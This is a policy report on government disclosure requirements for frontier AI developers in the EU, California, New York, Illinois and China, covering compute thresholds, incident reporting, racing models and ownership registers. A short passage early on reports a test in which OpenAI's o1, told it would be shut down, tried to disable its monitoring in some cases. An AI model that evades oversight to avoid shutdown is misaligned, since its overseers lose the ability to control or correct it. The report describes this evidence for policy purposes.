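# Disclosure requirements for advanced AI: safety benefits, privacy costs and alternatives

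## What governments ask AI developers and users to disclose

Disclosure requirements for advanced AI are legal duties to give specified information to a government body, the public or both. They fall mainly on the companies that build the largest AI models, though some rules and proposals also cover cloud companies that rent out computing power and people who use AI products. Requirements for developers are already in force in the European Union and California, and those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The duties range from filing a company's address to describing an accident in which a model hurt someone. For the most part, developers still decide whether to train or release a model, and the requirements depend on officials or the public to make good use of the information.

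### Why officials know less than developers

A developer is the first to learn what its model can do. It chooses the training data and runs the early tests, and its staff may use the model before it is released to the public, or even if it never is. Officials have only what the developer publishes and what anyone can learn by using the released product.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, quantifies this gap with scores from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rated 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average was 47% for information about a model's risks, 31% for what the developer did to reduce them and 15% for the model's effects once in use. The scores measure openness, so a careful company can score badly. An official who reads that company's publications then has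 little way to tell it from a careless one.

Some of the best-known evidence of dangerous behavior became public because a developer chose to release it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's o1 model in which testers gave the model signs that it was being monitored and would be shut down. In 5% of cases, it tried to disable the monitoring. OpenAI published the result in a document released with the model. A company that finds similar behavior in a model it keeps for internal use has less reason to publish the finding.

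California's legislators gave this unevenness as their reason for making reporting mandatory. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the state's frontier AI law, they found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

### Training compute as the threshold

Lawmakers who want reports only from the makers of the most powerful models need a way to identify those models. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would keep about 10,000 of those chips busy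 for a year.

The case for using compute as a proxy for risk starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors when developers train them with more computation. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

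The reasons for using a training compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, whereas test results require a trained model and user numbers are available only after release. A cloud company can confirm the figure without inspecting the model. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which examines ways around such rules, also says lawmakers use these thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify models in advance.

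The US training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's. It comes from an October 2023 executive order and was meant for models that did not yet exist. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered models already on the market, probably including GPT-4, according to Heim and Koessler. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the higher figure, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

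*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations of training compute. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable, publicly known models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. On either forecast, a fixed threshold would soon cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

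The state laws limit the burden with a second test, based on revenue. Most of their duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies. A revenue test can miss small firms that build influential and risky models. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on generic company characteristics for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

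The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is fixed, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

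Experts and lawmakers also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler favored counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The California and New York laws also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither method captures everything that makes a model capable. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers increasingly use computation when a model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

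Both groups conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and should not alone determine what safety measures a company must take. Compute thresholds therefore suit disclosure requirements better than stricter rules. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer wastes some effort on a report. The error is more serious when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because officials may never hear about it.

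### Identity, activity and safety information

The information that governments want falls into three kinds:

- Identity information concerns who someone is: names, addresses, owners, contacts and payment details.
- Activity information concerns what someone is doing, such as the size and date of a training run.
- Safety information concerns danger: risk assessments, test results and reports of incidents.

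President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered all three and remains a useful example, although it is no longer in force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about securing supplies for national defense. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The default threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

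These companies had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected training from attack. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they secured them. A third requirement covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out harmful behavior. Until the government issued testing guidance, that meant any results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

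Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The default threshold was 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could in theory complete a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days.

So the weights' owner was identity information, the clusters and training plans were activity information, and the red-team results were safety information. Officials can use a list of clusters and owners to find out whom to call, but not whether any model is dangerous. Red-team results may show whether a model is dangerous, but they may also help someone misuse it.

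### Three routes to the government

In the most direct form of disclosure, the developer reports to the regulator. For instance, a developer whose model escapes its control and injures someone must report that to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The developer knows the most about what happened, but because it is reporting on itself, it also has an interest in how the incident is portrayed.

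Governments can also get information from compute providers, companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to pass on the same information, but customers would not have to file anything. A cloud company has less reason than a developer to make the model look good, but it mostly sees who is paying and how much computation they use, so it can provide very little information about safety.

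In the remaining route, an AI company gives the government information about an ordinary user, which may include the content of conversations. For example, someone might show identification to open an account and later type what looks like a plan for an attack, and the company might then report the text and the person's name to the police. This kind of disclosure could affect anyone with an account, whereas compute thresholds limit developer reporting to a few large companies.

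### Confidential filing and publication

Disclosure laws can require developers to publish information or to report it only to the government, and California's does both. Large frontier developers must post their safety frameworks on their websites, along with summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use go to Cal OES, and both are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets only an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides disclosures the same way.

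The EU relies more on private filing than California does. According to a comparison of the laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies following the EU's code of practice send their safety framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Brookings considers California the more open of the two for this reason.

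Public disclosure and confidential filing each have drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues favor publication in many cases, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harms and government agencies have limited staff. But a company will leave out of a public document information it might give a regulator in confidence. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the company must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Confidential filing avoids much of the omission, but outsiders cannot check whether the agency read the report or acted on it.

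### From the 2023 order to the state laws

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a reporting program for AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The rescission removed the basis for the reporting program.

California's bill SB 1047 would have imposed duties on compute providers as well as developers and required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for the expert study that became the California report. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the shutdown requirement and imposed duties only on developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act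 in December 2025 and an amended version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who receives the reports | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
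| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the federal government has since moved toward some oversight of its own. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the administration then became markedly more concerned about such models. An order in June created a voluntary framework under which companies may give the government access to their models before release, but it does not require them to get a license.

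Officials in several places will therefore soon hold far more information about AI developers than they did in 2023. The case for collecting it depends on whether it leads anyone to make AI safer, and on how much privacy and confidentiality people and companies give up to provide it. It also depends on whether another design, such as an outside audit or a technical check that reveals only whether a rule was broken, could do better.

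## How a report to a regulator could make AI safer

A report to a regulator prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of it. If an AI model breaks into another company's computers during a test, for example, five things have to go right before a report can limit the damage.

| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The reporting duty covers this kind of event | 0.6 |
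| Detection | The developer notices the event | 0.8 |
| Truthful reporting | The developer reports it accurately | 0.8 |
| Understanding | Officials realize what the report means | 0.5 |
| Action | Someone with the power to help acts in time | 0.5 |

These figures are made up, and each assumes that the links above it have held. Multiplying them gives 0.096, so only about one such event in ten would lead to a useful response, even though every link holds at least half the time. If better preparation raised the probability of timely action from 0.5 to 0.9, the result would rise to about 0.17, whereas perfect detection would raise it only to 0.12.

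Collecting more personal data raises the product of these probabilities only if the data strengthen one of the links. Home addresses for the developer's engineers and payment records for its customers would not help anyone notice or understand this break-in. The phone number of an employee on duty at night might help, because officials could reach the company sooner. When the danger comes from a customer planning an attack, the customer's name could matter a great deal, but that is a different chain with its own probabilities.

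Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A broader duty covers more events, but it gives the same officials more reports to read. If coverage rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and understanding fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as a result, the product would drop to about 0.09, slightly lower than before.

The product can also be larger than the harm a report prevents. Even a perfect report adds little if the developer would have fixed the problem anyway or the victim would have called the authorities first.

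### Weak links in current laws

A single definition can cause a reporting rule to miss incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI writes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition, and warns of underreporting. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository.

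*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes gaps in how California's SB 53 ensures that companies report truthfully and that reports lead to action. The law provides no systematic way to check that companies are keeping their commitments, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. If a company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk, and the law does not set up any emergency response.

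State officials can at least pass a report to someone with more power to act. SB 53 lets them send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

### Effects that do not depend on an official's response

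A disclosure requirement can make AI safer even if no official ever responds to a report, for example by turning a company's published promises into legal obligations. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published safety framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas breaking a purely voluntary framework mostly risks bad publicity. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

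The strength of this effect depends on what the company promises. ARI points out that a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. Making promises enforceable therefore gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

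The prospect of reporting can also change what a company does beforehand. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of SB 53, describes the theory that customers and investors abandon companies that disclose bad practices, shareholders demand reform, and companies behave better to protect their reputations. This applies mainly to published information, because customers and investors don't see confidential incident reports. Any pressure from a confidential report has to come from the regulator.

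Expecting to file a report can also discourage a company from testing. If it has to report only the dangers it knows about, it can avoid an embarrassing report by not looking for them. Requiring particular tests would remove that option, but according to the Stanford essay, SB 53 does not prescribe any testing protocols or define what counts as an adequate risk assessment.

Finally, reports can provide evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Incident reports from several developers could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice, such as the same kind of monitoring failing repeatedly. But legislation is slow, so this benefit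 may arrive years after the first reports.

### Why companies with good news may stay silent

Governments would have less reason to require disclosure if companies disclosed enough on their own. The "unraveling" result in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom derived in separate papers in 1981, suggests that they would.

Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows only its own. If all of them stay silent, customers will assume an average score of 50, so every company above 50 gains by revealing its score. Once they do, customers will assume that the silent companies average 25, so every company above 25 gains by revealing its score too. This continues until only the companies with the very lowest scores stay silent, and customers infer from their silence that their scores are low.

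The argument holds only if customers can check what companies tell them. If they can't, a company with a score of 20 can claim 90. Customers then discount all such claims, so a company that scored 80 gains little by saying so, and its silence no longer looks suspicious. The argument also assumes that disclosing a score costs a company little and that customers know the company has one. If some companies have not tested their models, a company with bad results can pass for one of them by staying silent.

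The low transparency scores in the California report suggest that unraveling has not gone very far in AI. One plausible reason is that developers' claims are hard to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, and finds these descriptions extremely hard to verify by studying the finished model. A model may have memorized a document without ever reproducing it, and its answers don't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Some safety claims are easier to check because outside researchers can repeat many tests on a released model, but they can't do so for a model that the developer only uses internally.

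If the law requires companies to disclose, they can't legally stay silent, but their false statements are no easier to detect. Strauss argues in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that disclosure can align companies' incentives with the public's if prosecutors bring real cases against companies that make fraudulent claims about AI. To bring those cases, however, prosecutors need some way to find out that a claim is false.

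### When information makes a race more dangerous

More information can also increase risk if it reaches a developer's competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

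A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities up to 2. What happens depends on what they know.

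**Neither team knows its own capability or the other's.** If a team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. This expected loss of 0.005 cancels the gain. At lower safety levels, the gain is smaller than the loss because winning is worth less. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the probability of disaster is 0.

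When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to take risks to have a chance. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. Averaged over all possible winners, the probability of disaster is 0.33.

**Each team knows both capabilities.** If the leader has an advantage of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning would then also be just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where the two payoffs are equal, without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1, that limit is Δ, and the probability of disaster is 0.42.

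Two races show why the last two cases differ. In the first, the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is ahead by only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. In the second race, the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead of 1.2. Publicity helps here because the leader sees that it is far ahead and chooses complete safety instead of 0.75.

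Publicity therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Which effect is larger on average depends on the numbers, as the formulas in the paper show for two teams:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk with enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | Disaster risk with enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 0.42 | 0.30 |

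When teams know each other's capabilities, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. With enmity of 1 and capabilities up to 2, the risk is 0.42 with two teams and 0.67 with five.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and adding luck changes the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the team with the lower score some chance of winning. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first team wins with probability

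e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck also affects who wins, cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by less, so teams cut fewer corners. This matters most in close races with public information, where the temptation to cut corners was greatest. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. In their main example, the two are equally risky at an *m* of about 6, and public information is safer below that. Races in which no team knows any team's capability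 are still at least as safe as races in which each team knows only its own, but a company that tests its models can hardly avoid learning its own capability.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, led Americans to speed up their own program by showing them that they were narrowly behind. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, and the competitors were governments, not companies.

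Other models suggest that what a rival learns and how hostile it is both matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a moderately hostile trailing competitor will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other technical discoveries with a trailing competitor that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

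### What to publish and what to file confidentially

The racing models are mainly about what competitors know of each other's capabilities. Competitors learn nothing from a confidential filing unless it leaks, so the models give little reason to keep such information from a regulator. They are a reason not to publish a developer's training plans or latest internal results, at least if the leading companies are close together and a small lead is likely to decide the race.

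ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal law requiring developers to report to the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research. They would report every quarter and after any major change. These confidential filings could warn officials that progress was about to accelerate, but they would also contain information that competitors would want.

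The case for secrecy is weaker for safety practices. A description of how a company tests for biological risks reveals little about how close it is to a breakthrough, and it might reassure a competitor that it can be careful without falling behind. Some details still need protection. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities, though California already lets companies redact such details.

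Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder to build the trust that competitors may need to agree to slow down. As the missile race showed, rivals may assume the worst when they lack reliable information.

### The dispute over disclosure as a first step

Supporters of the state laws argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so they should start with disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. It was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets.

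Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case for what they call "trust but verify", a phrase from the California report, which Singer also helped write. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and want California to go further by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

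Disclosure requirements are also easier to pass than stricter rules. CSIS found that tougher state bills stalled while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The Stanford essay is less favorable about this, arguing that disclosure takes large developers some time and money but doesn't threaten their business the way a ban on releasing unsafe models would.

The essay's main objection is that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that failed defined safety tests. SB 53 lets a developer release a model that has failed the developer's own tests, which is a serious gap. The essay also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels did not end obesity. This argument is less convincing, because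 disclosure could have reduced both problems without solving either.

Shen and colleagues offer a more precise criticism. They identify three fallacies in laws on training data, each of which assumes away a gap:

- The *specification gap* lies between a law's purpose and the information it demands. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their personal data learns little from a general statement that the dataset includes personal information. They would need a way to ask about particular documents.
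- The *enforcement gap* lies between what companies must disclose on paper and what anyone can make them disclose accurately.
- The *impact gap* lies between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands.

These gaps closely match the links between an incident and a response. A law with a specification gap fails to cover the incident, one with an enforcement gap fails to secure a truthful report, and one with an impact gap produces a report that is not understood or acted on. However, Shen and colleagues studied training data, and regulators may find it easier to confirm a break-in than to reconstruct where a dataset came from.

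Nearly everyone on both sides of this debate wants some disclosure and thinks it needs checking. ARI calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency", and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also helped identify the three fallacies. The disagreement is over how long governments can rely on disclosure before adding stronger rules. ARI would add them now. Its federal blueprint combines government access to information with minimum safety standards and independent checks that companies meet them.

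Whether a disclosure law leads to stronger rules or replaces them depends partly on politics, and the states that followed California have made different choices. Illinois added independent audits of whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The Illinois audits will not determine whether a framework is good enough, because the auditors will judge each company against its own standards.

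## Registering developers and their owners

Before they receive any report about a dangerous model, New York and Illinois require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners. The statement names individuals but doesn't describe what the company's models can do. Any safety benefit would come from helping officials reach the right person, learn who controls a developer or enforce the other duties.

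### New York's disclosure statement

According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current statement on file. The statement goes to an office within the Department of Financial Services and must give:

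- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom is responsible for receiving government inquiries.

A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. If a founder holds 12%, an investment fund 8% and an engineer 1%, the company names the founder and the fund, as well as an investor who sold a 6% stake three years ago. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same company would have nobody to list. Officials lose little information when the shares trade in the United States, because federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to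 identify themselves publicly.

The statement must also include anything else the office requires. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the filed information changes materially. A private company that often raises money from new investors may therefore file much more often.

The department divides the cost of running the program among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The statute sets neither a fixed fee nor a formula for the shares. If the program cost $4 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000.

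A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The attorney general may be able to ask for more. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the law's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones as also covering a missing disclosure statement.

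The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of the three contacts. Section 1428 doesn't require the office to publish the owners' names or expressly keep them secret. The exemption from public records requests in the New York State Senate's text of the full act covers incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use, but not disclosure statements. A journalist who requested the owners' names might get them, unless the office relied on a general exemption such as the one for personal privacy.

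Section 1428 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later. The office is new, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

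### Illinois's version

Section 18 of the enacted Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires the disclosure statement to list owners, with the same 5% and 50% thresholds as New York and the same five-year history for private companies. The three contacts, the $1,000 daily penalty and the start date are also the same. Summaries of the Illinois law differ on whether the statement covers ownership.

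The main difference is that Illinois requires annual renewal. California has no equivalent filing, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. A developer working in all three states will therefore file nearly the same form twice, on different schedules.

Illinois also words its limit on publication differently. Its agency must leave "the contact information set forth in subsection (c)" out of what it publishes, but that subsection covers the whole statement, including business addresses and owners. It is debatable whether an owner's name counts as contact information.

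### Filing about models in the EU and services in China

The EU's closest equivalent applies to models instead of companies. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the two-week deadline can arrive before the model is finished. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

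Unlike the state filings, this notifies officials that a particular powerful model exists or is on its way. Article 54 also requires most developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there as a responsible contact. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

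China requires companies to file information about services they offer to the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They submit details of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. In August 2023, new rules extended this duty to generative AI services that could have the same effects and added a security assessment.

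For generative AI, the process works much like licensing because companies generally need to complete it before launch. The administration had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Much of the assessment concerns political content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer.

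| System | What triggers a filing | What the company files | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | A large developer builds, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | Names, offices, owners and contacts | A list of developers |
| EU | A model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will | Evidence that the model meets the condition | A list of models with systemic risk |
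| China | A company offers an influential algorithm or generative AI service to the public | Details of the service and a security assessment | Lists of services and the companies behind them |

China's filings reveal the most about how a system behaves, but they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. New York and Illinois do cover the developer of such a model, but the disclosure statement doesn't have to name the model.

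### What a list of well-known companies adds

If Brookings' estimate for California is a guide, only about five to eight companies will have to register, and officials could name most of them already. The contacts are still useful because knowing the company doesn't tell an official which employee to call in the middle of the night. If each of the three contacts answered 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would answer about 97% of the time. But they might all be away on a public holiday, and neither state requires them to be on duty or to have the authority to shut a model down. Officials could fix both problems by asking for a staffed emergency number, which would also require less personal information than three employees' names.

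The list of owners could reveal hidden or foreign control. A foreign government with a large stake in a developer might press it for access to model weights or influence its decisions about safety. But the largest investors in a company with over $500 million in revenue have usually drawn attention already, and the federal Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review many foreign investments. The two state laws don't specify what officials should do if they find a worrying owner.

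A 5% threshold also leaves room for evasion. One person could hold a fifth of a developer through five funds with 4% each, and none would appear on the list unless officials learned of the connection. New York's law doesn't define "beneficially own", and some kinds of control involve little ownership. Anthropic, for example, gave the power to elect a majority of its directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company. It is unclear whether such a trust would have to be listed.

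False statements about ownership are easier to prove than false statements about safety. A prosecutor can compare the list of owners with share records, whereas a company can defend an optimistic risk assessment as an honest judgment. New York's general criminal law also prohibits knowingly filing a false document with a public office. Easier proof mostly helps against companies that lie about their owners, which is not the main danger from advanced AI.

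Registration may help most by supporting the other disclosure duties. With a list of large developers, the office can notice when one has not sent its regular summary of the risks from internal use. The fees also pay for staff to read the reports. This would help officials understand incidents and respond to them, which matters more than having another address on file.

### What registration misses

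A company has to recognize that the law applies to it and register. Officials have no independent record of who has used more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that trains a model in secret can also skip registration without being noticed. The threat of a daily penalty works on companies officials already know about. To find the others, officials would need information from someone else, such as a compute provider or an employee.

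Some developers that officials do know about will also be exempt. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product may have no duty to file. If it began selling a very successful model in February, it could still be exempt until the following January. The EU avoids this problem because its notification duty depends on the model rather than revenue.

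Even a complete and accurate list would not help officials decide which developer to worry about, because two companies with similar offices and investors could file almost identical statements even if one ran a far more dangerous model.

### Lessons from company-ownership registers

Governments have much more experience with general registers of beneficial owners, which they set up mainly to fight money laundering and corruption. Criminals often hide money behind a chain of companies, so an investigator who finds the first company learns only the name of the second. The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011) examined 213 large corruption cases and found that 150 involved at least one company or similar legal entity that hid who really owned the money. A register can show an investigator the owner in one search, when finding out might otherwise take months of requests to several countries.

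Public access can make such a register more accurate because outsiders can spot errors. *The Companies We Keep* (Global Witness, 2018) found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two in the UK's open register. Penalties for false entries have limited effect without checks. The first person the UK convicted of filing false information had registered companies in politicians' names and said he did it to show that nobody verified the entries. The UK has since introduced identity checks.

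A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their company-ownership registers to the public by January 2020. Anyone could see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. In November 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down this public access as a serious interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. It reasoned that an unlimited number of people could use the registers to build a picture of someone's wealth and investments, and that owners could hardly defend themselves once others had copied the data.

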